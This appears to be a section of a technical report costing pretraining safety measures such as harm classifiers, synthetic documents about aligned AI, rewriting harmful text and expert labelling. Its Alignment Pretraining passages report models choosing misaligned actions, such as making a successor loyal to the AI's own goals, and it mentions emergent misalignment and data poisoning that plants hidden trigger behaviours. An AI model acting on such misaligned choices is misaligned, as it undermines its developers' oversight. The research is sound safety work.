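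Disagreement on 5.6% of documents hardly matters for quality filtering, because a slightly worse web page in the training set does no harm, but it may matter a great deal for safety. If dangerous documents make up 1% of the corpus, a classifier could miss every one of them and still agree with its teacher on 99% of documents. FastText is therefore safer as the first stage of a cascade, with a threshold low enough that it misses few dangerous documents, than as the only classifier.

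In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) used fastText to choose the best tenth of pools of up to a trillion tokens. They ran it on one machine with four 96-core processors and no GPUs. The choice of classifier matters most when the pool is large. Running a classifier the size of ModernBERT over a pool ten times the size of the training set would have added 44% to the compute needed to train their largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

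Before training fastText, Shum and colleagues scored 900,000 documents with six Llama models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. They put this set-up work at 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, "equivalent to 25 H100 hours". An H100 can't do that much 16-bit work in 25 hours, because it would have to run at about twice its normal peak speed. They probably divided by the higher peak that Nvidia advertises for specially pruned networks and assumed perfect utilisation. At 25% of the normal peak, the job would have taken about 200 GPU-hours. Calculating GPU-hours from FLOPs can therefore give a figure that is far too low, while measuring them on an untuned pipeline, as O'Brien did, can give one that is far too high.

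### Sharing a pass that already exists

A developer that already scores its corpus for quality loads every document, converts it to tokens and runs it through an encoder. A safety filter can use the same pass, because most of the computation goes into producing the encoder's representation of the text, and turning that representation into a score takes very little. A second score for dangerous biology and a third for chemical weapons would each add a few thousand parameters to a model with hundreds of millions. If the filters don't share an encoder, a developer that wants to filter five topics may have to run five classifiers over the same text.

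This works only if the encoder stays the same for every topic. *CCI3.0-HQ* describes a quality classifier whose developers froze the encoder and trained only the final layer, so another team could in principle have added a safety score to the same run. A frozen encoder can be less accurate, because a classifier that adapts its whole network to one topic can learn distinctions that a shared representation misses. Rathi and Radford's frozen ModernBERT fell well short of their purpose-built models. The *Gaperon* developers had a language model label documents by domain, topic and type as well as quality, but they fine-tuned their classifier on quality alone.

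Even with a separate safety classifier, the quality and safety scans can share the reading and preparation of the text, which may be much of the expense if O'Brien's idle GPUs are typical. A developer can also run the safety classifier only on text that passes quality filtering. If that is a tenth of the pool, P/D in the formula falls from ten to about one. The developer needs to scan slightly more text than it plans to train on, to replace what the safety filter removes. Chen and colleagues did this by starting from a larger pool, so that their filtered dataset had as many examples as the unfiltered one.

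Developers can avoid repeat scans by storing the classifier's scores. O'Brien and colleagues built one filter with a threshold of 0.0105 and a much more lenient one with a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. Both used the same classifier, so the second filter needs no new scan if the scores are stored. The same scores can be used for every later model trained on that text. A developer has to run a classifier again when it adds new text, changes its definition of what is dangerous, or replaces the classifier.

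## Generating synthetic training documents

Besides removing text from the pretraining data, a developer can add documents written by a language model. The model can write them from scratch, such as a news article about an AI system that accepts being shut down. It can also work from an existing document, for example by rewording a hateful web page or adding a comment to it. Working from an existing document takes more compute per generated token because the model has to process the original first.

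### Reading, writing and training

Let g be the number of active parameters in the generator and N the number in the model being trained. R is the number of tokens the generator reads, W the number it writes, and K the number that ends up in the training set. W can be much larger than K, because it includes rejected drafts and any reasoning the generator writes before its answer. The three parts of the cost are then

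- reading the prompts: 2gR FLOPs
- writing: 2gW FLOPs
- training on the result: 6NK FLOPs.

As a share of a training run on D tokens, generation costs

(g / 3N) × (R + W) / D.

If all the generated text is used and processing the prompts takes negligible compute, generating the text takes more compute than training on it only when the generator has over three times as many parameters as the trained model. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the threshold is about 21 billion parameters, and many research groups use larger generators. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the threshold is 300 billion, and few developers would use a generator that large for bulk text.

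Training on synthetic documents takes no extra compute if their tokens replace others in the corpus. If the developer adds them instead, a corpus with 1% more tokens takes 1% more training compute.

### Why writing takes more GPU time than its FLOPs suggest

A generator writes one token at a time, so its GPU spends much of the time waiting for data from memory. Engineers compensate by running many requests at once, but each request needs its own working memory, which limits how many fit on a GPU.

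In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) measured utilisation for both training and generating text on Nvidia GH200s. Training ran at 39–42% and generation at 5–15%, even after they had tuned the generator's settings. At 40% utilisation, training therefore does about three to eight times as much computation per GPU-hour as generation. Measured in computation, generating a token takes more than training on it once the generator is over three times the size of the trained model. Measured in GPU-hours, that threshold falls to between 0.4 and 1.1 times the trained model's size.

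Reasoning tokens increase the compute needed to generate documents. Many recent models write a chain of thought before they answer, and the developer usually discards it. Each discarded token takes as much computation as one the developer keeps, and the generator produces both at the same low utilisation.

Long prompts are less of a problem because the generator processes a prompt all at once, which is efficient. A developer can often avoid most of this processing through prompt caching, in which the system stores its intermediate results for an opening passage that many requests share, such as fixed instructions. Caching doesn't help with a document that appears in only one request. Even with caching, a long prompt adds work, because the generator has to read the stored results for every token it writes, and those results take up memory that other requests could have used.

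The table shows the compute needed to generate a 700-token document, relative to the compute needed to train on it once. It assumes that the generator is as large as the trained model, and that utilisation is 40% for reading and training and 10% for writing.

| What the generator processes | FLOPs, relative to training | GPU-hours, relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| 700 tokens written, prompt cached | 0.3 | 1.3 |
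| The same, with a 1,000-token prompt read afresh | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| The same, with 2,000 reasoning tokens and the prompt cached | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Both | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Turning off reasoning saves far more GPU time here than caching the prompt. A developer would have to test whether the documents would be as good without reasoning.

### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known safety experiment with free-standing documents in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its training text describes AI systems. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 questions, each describing a situation in which an AI system can choose an aligned or a misaligned action. In one, the system can make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own.

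For 2,671 of these questions, they generated documents about AI systems in similar situations, in forms such as research papers, news articles and science fiction. On average, each question had 2,815 documents in which the system chose the aligned action and 2,780 in which it chose the misaligned one. In total, there were 14.9 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens. They held back the other 1,503 questions to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

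Tice and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. One also received the aligned documents, at about 1% of its training tokens, and another received the misaligned ones. The base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without synthetic documents, compared with 9% with the aligned documents. On the held-back questions, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI from the corpus, with no synthetic documents, lowered the rate on the main questions only to 31%.

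The difference also remained after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, these questions offered only two options, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for tests that required carrying out a plan.

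A developer that wants only the safety benefit needs the aligned half, about 7.5 million documents and 5.5 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues generated their documents with four open models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, including a reasoning version of OLMo 3 32B, and two small commercial models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The estimate below treats all six as 32-billion-parameter models and assumes a 1,000-token prompt and 1,500 reasoning tokens per document, with the same utilisations as before. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 H100-hours.

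| Part of the generation cost | Share of training FLOPs | H100-hours | Share of training H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the documents | 1.5% | 990 | 5% |
| Reading every prompt afresh | 2.1% | 340 | 2% |
| Reasoning before each document | 3.2% | 2,030 | 10% |
| Total | 6.8% | 3,360 | 17% |

At $2 an hour, the estimate ranges from about $2,000 for writing alone to $6,700 for everything. The lower end assumes good caching, which is plausible because thousands of documents shared each question. The upper end assumes every generator reasoned at length, but only some of the six were reasoning models. Treating the 12- and 15-billion-parameter generators as 32-billion-parameter ones also makes the estimate too high.

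With a commercial generator, the developer pays by the token instead. At $1 per million output tokens, 5.5 billion tokens would cost $5,500, and providers usually charge for reasoning tokens as output too. Under the assumptions above, writing on rented GPUs costs about $0.36 per million tokens, so a commercial generator could easily cost several times as much.

Generation takes a smaller share of compute as the trained model grows. If the same generators supplied 1% of the tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters, the high estimate would be about 0.5% of training FLOPs and a little over 1% of GPU-hours.

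Synthetic documents do not always work, and they cost as much to write when they fail. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on synthetic documents that contained false information about biological threats, and found no substantial benefit over filtering. Tice and colleagues found that their aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to behave badly in general. Changing a model's expectations of how an AI assistant behaves may be easier than overwriting its knowledge, but these two experiments are too different to settle that.

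### Reflections inserted into ordinary documents

Minder and colleagues added their synthetic text to existing documents. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and harm. A generator read part of a web document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing any articles that applied. They inserted the reflection where the generator had stopped reading, preceded by a marker that they later used to introduce the assistant's replies. They wanted the model to learn the assistant's values throughout pretraining, before post-training gave it the assistant's role.

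They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens this way, with reflections in 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the total. A classifier had flagged half the annotated text as harmful, and the other half was a random sample of harmless text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and totaled 2.7 billion, or 0.55% of the training mix. In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model did.

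The 0.55% figure understates the compute needed for generation, because the generator had to read far more than it wrote. The annotated documents averaged about 1,040 tokens, and the rule for choosing the insertion point places it 55% of the way through on average, so the generator read roughly 570 tokens for every 53 kept.

The generator was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The prompt asked for a short analysis of each document and both first-person and third-person versions of the reflection, but the main runs used only the first-person version. Each request included the whole constitution and a long set of instructions. The table assumes 4,000 tokens of fixed instructions and a total of 200 generated tokens per document.

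| Job | Tokens | Share of training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents up to the insertion point | 29 billion | 2.0% |
| Writing the first-person reflections | 2.7 billion | 0.2% |
| Writing all the output, including the unused parts | 10 billion | 0.7% |
| Reading the fixed instructions afresh each time | 206 billion | 14% |
| Training on the reflections | 2.7 billion | 0.55% |

Reading the documents takes about eleven times as many FLOPs as writing the reflections used in the main runs, and nearly three times as many as writing all the output, including what went unused. Writing could still take more GPU time than reading, because writing 200 tokens at 10% utilisation takes longer than reading 570 at 40%. Without caching, processing the instructions would take more compute than everything else combined.

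The measured cost was much higher than any of these figures suggest. Minder and colleagues report that generating the text, which made up 0.55% of the corpus, took about 13,012 GPU-hours, while training the 3-billion-parameter model took about 6,300. At $2 an hour, generation would cost about $26,000 and training about $12,600. Scanning a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens to find the harmful documents took only 579 GPU-hours.

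The generator occupied a GPU for an average of 0.9 seconds per document, long enough to process about 7,500 tokens even at 5% utilisation. The document and output total fewer than 800 tokens, or about 4,800 if the model read the instructions afresh each time. Idle GPU time could explain some of the difference, as could reasoning tokens, since Qwen's models can reason before answering. A calculation from parameters and stored tokens would have underestimated the GPU time by a factor of nearly eighty. The gap was about the same size for the keyword-and-classifier filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Developers planning a generation job should therefore time a sample of a few thousand documents before relying on a FLOP estimate.

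To choose their generator, Minder and colleagues timed about ten models on small samples and extrapolated to 102 million documents, twice the number they eventually used. The estimates ranged from 10,800 GPU-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 1.7 million for Kimi K2.5, a very large open model. Parameter count was a poor predictor of GPU time, since gpt-oss-120b has more than three times the parameters of the Qwen model they chose but needed half the GPU time or less. They preferred Qwen because their automated judge accepted 95.4% of its reflections, against 90.6% for gpt-oss-120b, and the gap was wider on harmful documents.

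Tuning also cut the estimates substantially. For GLM-4.5-Air, storing parameters at lower precision and sending more requests at once reduced the estimate from 89,900 GPU-hours to 32,000. For the Qwen model, the estimate fell from 37,500 to 21,900, partly because a lower-precision setting doubled the number of requests that could run at once.

Using a strong model to check all 51.4 million reflections would probably have taken many times the 13,012 GPU-hours used to generate them. Kimi K2.5, the slowest model in the comparison, served as the judge for refining the prompts and comparing generators on samples of 5,000 documents. The final training set kept nearly every reflection that the generator produced.

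Classifier errors also added to the cost. When Claude Opus 4.6 rescored a sample of the documents that the classifier had rated most severe, it agreed with the rating for only 3% of them. Much of the "harmful" half was therefore harmless text. This did little damage here because the method needs reflections on harmless documents anyway, but a project that rewrites only harmful text would waste a generation on each false positive.

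Training on synthetic text can also take more compute than its token count suggests. In one variant, Minder and colleagues added the reflections in a special stage at the end of training, putting one document in each training window and leaving the rest of the window empty. This stage took 1,900 GPU-hours, nearly a third of the compute for a full run. They attribute this compute use to their implementation and expect that packing several documents into each window would eliminate most of it.

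Generation takes a smaller share of training compute for a larger model. With the same generator and proportion of annotated documents, it would take about 6% of the training GPU-hours for a model with 100 billion active parameters, which is still much more than scanning would take. A laboratory might reduce this share by caching the instructions, dropping the unused output and switching off any reasoning.

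### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also rewrite a harmful document instead of removing it or commenting on it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this on a large scale for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used Llama 3.1 8B to reword documents that scored 1 to 3, with 12 prompts for different formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.

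For documents with scores of 4 or 5, they generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then had the Llama model turn these dialogues into educational articles about the moral questions involved, so the most harmful text went through a generator twice.

Maini and colleagues tested what each kind of text added by fine-tuning their models on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and then measuring how often the models complied with harmful requests.

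| Training text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With reworded documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |

Removing all data that wasn't clearly safe made the model more compliant, while adding each kind of synthetic text made it less so. The compliance rate was about 8% when harmful passages were also tagged with a special marker. Tagging needs the classifier's scores but no generator, so it may be the best value of these measures for a developer that has already scored its data.

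The rewritten dataset contains over 100 billion tokens. Writing 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and reading originals of the same total length takes another 1.6 × 10²¹. Minder and colleagues' description of the finished model implies that it trained on about a trillion tokens, which would take 1.0 × 10²² FLOPs. Generation would add about 31% to the training FLOPs. At the utilisations assumed earlier, it would add nearly 80% to the GPU-hours and cost about $11,000. A passage in *Safety Pretraining* puts the synthetic data at 300 billion tokens, which would triple the added compute and its cost.

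Scoring the text may have taken even more compute. Maini and colleagues scored it with both a small classifier and Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model, and used the higher score. If the Qwen model processed all 600 billion tokens that they filtered, it used about 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, more than twice as many as the rewriting.

These percentages are high mainly because the trained model was small. The generator had almost five times as many parameters, more than enough to make generating a token take more computation than training on it. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and the same proportion of rewritten text, generation would add about 0.5% to the training FLOPs and a little over 1% to the GPU-hours.

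### Synthesis for general training

Developers also generate training text for reasons unrelated to safety, chiefly because they are running short of good human writing. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes one such system, SYNPRO, and breaks down its compute use in H100-hours. A generator with about a billion parameters rephrases each original document and converts it into other forms, such as questions and answers. Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train the generator to write well, stay faithful to the original and produce text that the model being pretrained could still learn from.

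| Part of the cost | 400-million-parameter model | 1.1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the generator | 26 hours (11.8%) | 29 hours (4.7%) |
| Running the generator | 33 hours (14.9%) | 89 hours (14.5%) |
| Pretraining | 162 hours (73.3%) | 496 hours (80.8%) |

The whole pipeline used 26.7% of the total compute for the smaller model and 19.2% for the larger one. Yu and Xiong expect this share to keep falling as models grow. However, almost all of the fall so far came from training the generator, a set-up step that used nearly the same amount of compute for both models and so took a smaller share of the larger total. The share used to run the generator hardly changed.

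This is because the smaller model reused its data more. It trained on 60 tokens for each token of original text, and the larger one on 26. Reuse spreads the compute used to generate a document over many training passes. If both models had reused their data equally, synthesis would have taken a clearly smaller share of compute for the larger model. For a single pass, synthesis took about four times as much compute as training at 400 million parameters and 1.6 times as much at 1.1 billion. Those ratios are the better comparison for safety documents that a model trains on only once.

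Training the generator also increased the share of usable text. Yu and Xiong checked a sample of reformatted documents and found that 34.8% of those from the untrained generator were faithful to the original, compared with 96.1% after training. If a developer had to discard every unfaithful document, the untrained generator would need nearly three times as much compute per usable token. For a large job, that saving alone could justify a few dozen GPU-hours of training.

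General-purpose synthetic data offsets part of its cost by producing better models. SYNPRO's 1.1-billion-parameter model performed about as well as one trained on the same number of tokens with no repetition. Safety text doesn't bring that benefit, but developers can generate it with the same pipeline. A developer that already uses a model to rewrite web pages for quality could add safety instructions to the same prompt and pay only for the extra tokens. Minder and colleagues note that laboratories already spend heavily on generating pretraining data, so they often have the necessary servers and software.

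### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus

Every extrapolation above assumes that synthetic text must make up the same share of a larger corpus. This is roughly true for rewriting, because a corpus with ten times as much web text contains about ten times as much harmful text to rewrite. It is also true for reflections if the developer wants them on a constant proportion of documents. The assumption may not hold for free-standing documents, because 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI systems might be enough for any model. But their influence might also fade as the rest of the corpus grows.

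The table compares the options at $2 per GPU-hour. The story figures cover only the writing, with a 32-billion-parameter generator. Including the reasoning and prompts assumed earlier would slightly more than triple them. The reflection figures are scaled up from the cost Minder and colleagues measured.

| Size of corpus | Fixed 5.5 billion tokens of stories | Stories at 1% of the corpus | Reflections on 10% of documents |
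|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 trillion tokens | $2,000 | $2,000 | $26,000 |
| 5 trillion tokens | $2,000 | $18,000 | $260,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | $2,000 | $54,000 | $780,000 |

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $12.6 million at 40% utilisation. The estimated cost of writing the stories differs by a factor of 27 between the two assumptions, but under both it is less than half a per cent of the cost of the training run. The cost of computation alone is therefore unlikely to deter a large developer.

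Document variety could be harder to scale. Tice and colleagues already generated about 2,800 aligned documents for each question. To reach 1% of 15 trillion tokens, they would need either 77,000 documents per question, many of them probably near-copies, or about 73,000 questions.

The experiments so far don't show which of the two possibilities is right. Tice and colleagues trained all their main models on corpora of about the same size, and they leave the question to future research. They cite a data poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, which found that a nearly constant number of malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of different sizes. That favours a fixed number, but the comparison is imperfect. A poisoned document typically teaches a response to a rare trigger phrase that little other text mentions, while documents about well-behaved AI systems have to compete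 with all the other text about AI, which grows with the corpus. Tice and colleagues' deliberately broad blocklist for removing such text flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data.

Another of their results suggests that synthetic documents don't need to make up a constant 1% of the data throughout training. They got most of the benefit from 500 million synthetic tokens added late in training, either spread through the 50-billion-token midtraining stage or mixed half and half with ordinary text in a final billion tokens. After post-training, the model given the half-and-half mix chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen ten times as many synthetic tokens from the start. If this holds for larger models, the cost depends more on the length of the final stage than on the size of the corpus. The result may not hold for every kind of document, since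 Minder and colleagues found that late reflections changed a model's values less than early ones.

Minder and colleagues trained at two scales but kept the proportion of annotated documents at about a tenth in both. The number of reflections rose from 10 million to 51.4 million, and the benefit in moral dilemmas rose from about 2 percentage points to 18. The model and the corpus also grew, so any of the three increases could have caused the improvement. A direct test would be to add the same documents to corpora of several sizes and measure whether the effect shrinks as the corpus grows. Reusing the documents would cost almost nothing, but each corpus would need its own training run.

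## Labels and expert judgement

Classifiers learn from examples that people have sorted, and generators follow instructions that people have written, but people can't judge every document themselves. The pretraining set in *Deep Ignorance* has 409,935,485 documents. Reading them at one minute each would take 6.8 million hours, or about 3,400 people working full time for a year. The average document has about 1,200 tokens and would actually take most people around four minutes. Even at one minute each, reading only the 8.4% of documents that the keyword list flagged would take 575,000 hours.

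People define what the classifier should detect, label examples and check samples of its output. In the published studies, they did surprisingly little of this work. Most of the examples came from language models or from work that other researchers had already paid for.

### Where the labels came from

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of dangerous biology from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) first worked out how a language model could help an attacker at each stage of an attack. Academics and consultants then wrote questions about knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous material but safe to publish.

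Li's group also compiled two collections of biology papers, 24,453 on topics related to biological threats and 66,360 on general biology. The first includes the papers on which the benchmark's questions are based. For the second, they sampled general biology papers, left out everything in the first collection and used keywords to exclude papers on the benchmark's topics. A "harmless" label therefore means that a paper passed a keyword search, whether or not a biologist read it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the keyword list is not public, so outsiders can't easily check how well it worked.

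These papers supplied only part of the classifier's 198,184 training examples.

| Source of the label | Threat-related | Other | Share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collections released with WMDP | 15,231 | 59,041 | 37.5% |
| Papers rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 32.5% |
| Web documents judged by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 | 30.0% |

The original collection consists almost entirely of scientific papers, but dangerous knowledge on the web can also appear in lectures, news articles or exam questions. To cover these other formats, O'Brien's group had a small Llama model rewrite each threat-related paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. Each version kept the original paper's label.

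The larger Llama model also labelled about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged. Across the training, validation and test sets, it labelled only 11% of them as threat-related. That is probably a better guide to the keyword list's precision on ordinary web pages than the 44% the list achieved on the labelled test set. Some of the test labels also came from Llama, so the classifier's score partly measures how well its output matches Llama's. If both models misclassified some kind of document in the same way, the score would not reveal it.

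Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they generated some. For harmless text, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. For harmful text, they had a version of Sonnet trained only to be helpful answer questions from WMDP. They also used WMDP to test the models they trained on filtered data. A classifier that recognised only text resembling WMDP answers could therefore do well in both the classifier comparison and the model tests, yet miss other dangerous material. Chen's group also read samples of the flagged text and found the kind of information they wanted to remove, but reading flagged text can only reveal false alarms, not harmful documents the classifier missed.

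Rathi and Radford needed to label every token, which would be tedious by hand, so they used their sparse autoencoder. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each of its features, and Claude Sonnet 4 identified the medical ones. After the researchers discarded features with poor descriptions, about 600 medical features remained. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations more active than average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than just its last word. They chose these settings mostly by looking at the results.

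Sonnet 4 labeled 128,000 whole documents for the document classifier. Assuming 1,500 tokens per document and a price of $3 per million input tokens, the labeling would cost about $580.

Synthetic documents need human judgement too, because somebody has to decide what a good one looks like. For Minder and colleagues' dataset, six co-authors reviewed 83 of the constitution-based reflections, some more than once, for a total of 120 reviews. They used these reviews to revise their automated judge's prompt about 50 times. The finished dataset has about 430,000 reflections for every human review.

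The judge eventually agreed with the reviewers on about 80% of decisions to accept or reject. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.37 to 0.55. However, kappa could vary by 0.13 between runs of the same prompt, and the reviewers were still adding reviews while the prompt changed. These figures are good enough for choosing between generators but are weak evidence about rare, serious mistakes among millions of reflections.

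### What the human part costs

WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, according to Li and colleagues, or at least $48 per question. The total is over six times the cost of the GPU-hours for one *Deep Ignorance* training run, at $2 an hour, and about 0.05% of the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final run. O'Brien's group could use the collections without paying to develop them again, but a developer that wanted to filter a topic no existing collection covers would have to do this work itself.

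The price is high because the questions needed expert review and legal advice as well as writing. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners. Lawyers advised on export controls, and expert reviewers removed the most hazardous questions from the public set.

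The people best able to recognise truly dangerous text would have to read and discuss it, so a developer that wants better labels needs secure systems and experts it can trust with the material. The public questions avoid this problem by testing related knowledge. Some evidence suggests this works. The Center for AI Safety reports that a method for removing the public knowledge from a finished model also removed knowledge that the private questions tested. But that experiment tested a change to a finished model, and a filter trained on related knowledge could still miss the most specialised documents.

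Labelling is cheaper when it doesn't need a specialist. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human and synthetic preference data, in which each example records which of two answers is better. Its estimate for human data, $1.30 per example, is based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. Its synthetic examples cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, at an inference provider's July 2026 prices.

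Nearly all of the synthetic cost went on judging. Generating the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while judging them cost $1,052.67, because the judge compared each pair of answers 32 times and took the majority verdict. A single judgement cost about $0.0003, but the texts were short. At the same prices, judging an average web document from the *Deep Ignorance* corpus once would cost about $0.0006, if the model wrote as much before deciding.

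The table compares this with the crowdworker price and with the cost of a specialist, assuming the specialist charges $100 an hour and spends ten minutes on each document.

| Who judges | 1,000 documents | 200,000 documents | 410 million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, once | $0.60 | $120 | $250,000 |
| Crowdworker | $1,300 | $260,000 | $530 million |
| Specialist | $17,000 | $3.3 million | $6.8 billion |

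A frontier laboratory could afford to have specialists label a training set of 200,000 documents, but it would be hard to justify paying them to sort obvious cases. A group the size of O'Brien's could afford them only for a small audit. Having a language model judge the whole corpus would cost such a group about eight times as much as training its own model, even at $0.0006 a document.

Banerjee and colleagues' results give some support to using cheap labels first. Their models reached high win rates against reference answers for $200 to $400 with synthetic data. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, and it never became competitive on summarisation. However, synthetic data stopped helping early, which they attribute to the limits of the small generator and single judge.

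All of this evidence concerns post-training. Most people can say which of two summaries they prefer, but few can say whether a protocol would help someone make a virus more infectious. Even with ordinary text, two of the researchers agreed on only 80% of helpfulness comparisons and 60% of summarisation comparisons. Human data was not reliably better either. Models trained on one dataset, which inferred people's preferences from Reddit scores, ended up worse than before training. A developer should therefore ask how a set of labels was made, including the "harmless" label on papers selected by keyword search.

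In January 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to have workers in Kenya label text describing violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. OpenAI wanted the labels for a toxicity filter. The contracts were worth about $200,000 and set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. OpenAI therefore paid between $0.45 and $1.61 per passage, a range that includes Banerjee's estimate.

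All four workers Time interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama ended the arrangement eight months early. Treating the workers decently would have meant fewer passages per shift and proper psychological support, both of which would have raised the price. Language models can now do much of this reading, but people still have to check the results, and the samples they check will contain a high proportion of disturbing text.

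### Why a good test score can hide a poor filter

Labels that take little work to produce can create more work later, because dangerous text is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of dangerous documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 99% of the documents it flags will be dangerous. If only one document in a thousand is dangerous, as might be the case on the web, that share falls to 9%, because there are 999 harmless documents it could wrongly flag for every dangerous one.

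SafeLM, the classifier behind Minder and colleagues' reflections, is an extreme case. Maini's group built it for *Safety Pretraining*, using their scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). When Claude Opus 4.6 audited 975 documents that SafeLM had rated 5, it confirmed only 2.7% of the ratings and gave 61% of the documents a 0 or 1. Typical false alarms included domain ownership records, search engine spam, source code, and chemical safety data sheets. Many of these probably contain words that also appear in harmful text.

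SafeLM's middle ratings were also too high. Opus gave a lower rating to 85% of the documents that SafeLM had rated 3 and 98% of those it had rated 4. SafeLM rarely rated flagged documents too low. Of 1,000 that it had rated 3 or 4, Opus rated only three as severe. Opus may have made mistakes, and no person checked the ratings in this audit, but those mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

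The audit allows a rough estimate of how much training data a filter based on SafeLM would waste. Minder's group treated any rating of 3 or more as harmful, which covered 4.7% of documents. More than half of those had a rating of exactly 3, and Opus rated most of them below 3. Including the documents that Opus lowered from 5 to 0 or 1, at least 62% of the documents classed as harmful were not harmful by Opus's standard. If they were of average length, they contained about 17 billion of the 27.6 billion tokens classed as harmful. One of the comparison models learned nothing from this text, so it may have lost over 3% of its training data for no benefit. An audit of 2,000 documents would have cost about $10 at an assumed $5 per million tokens.

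SafeLM's false alarms did little harm to Minder and colleagues' own method, but harmful documents that SafeLM missed usually got no reflection. The researchers audited only documents that SafeLM had rated 3 or higher, so they didn't measure how many harmful documents it missed.

A filter's misses are much harder to measure than its precision. An expert who reads 1,000 flagged documents can estimate precision to within about three percentage points, whatever the size of the corpus. At ten minutes each, that takes about 170 hours. To look for misses, the expert has to read documents that the filter kept, almost all of which will be harmless. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* cleared about 375 million pretraining documents. If an expert read 3,000 of them at random and found nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. That would leave up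 to 375,000 dangerous documents in the training set. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would mean reading about three million documents, which would take 500,000 hours.

An auditor can save time by sampling mostly from documents that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. This won't catch a dangerous document that the classifier scored far below the threshold, such as a protocol in a language that was rare in its training data. Experts could instead plant documents known to be dangerous and count how many the filter catches, but the result applies only to the kinds of document they thought to plant.

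### Making do with bad labels

Rathi and Radford tested how much these errors affect the finished model. They randomly flipped some of the labels from their best token classifier, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. The classifier already disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in ten raises that to about 19%. They found that when the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective, while further errors mattered less once the rate was high. This is a reason to spend money on good labels.

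Rathi and Radford argue that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold. The filter then removes nearly all of the medical text it targets, along with much other text, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. When they trained models with increasingly aggressive filters, larger models came closer to the goal of poor medical knowledge and good knowledge of everything else. Aggressive filtering still made the models somewhat worse at the subjects they were supposed to keep.

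This is encouraging for a developer with plenty of text and compute, but Rathi and Radford tested an easier case than a developer with a bad classifier would face. They lowered the threshold only on their best classifier. A good classifier tends to give dangerous text higher scores than harmless text, so a lower threshold catches the remaining dangerous text without removing much harmless text. A bad classifier may give some dangerous documents very low scores, so its developer would have to remove far more harmless text to catch them, and might still miss them.

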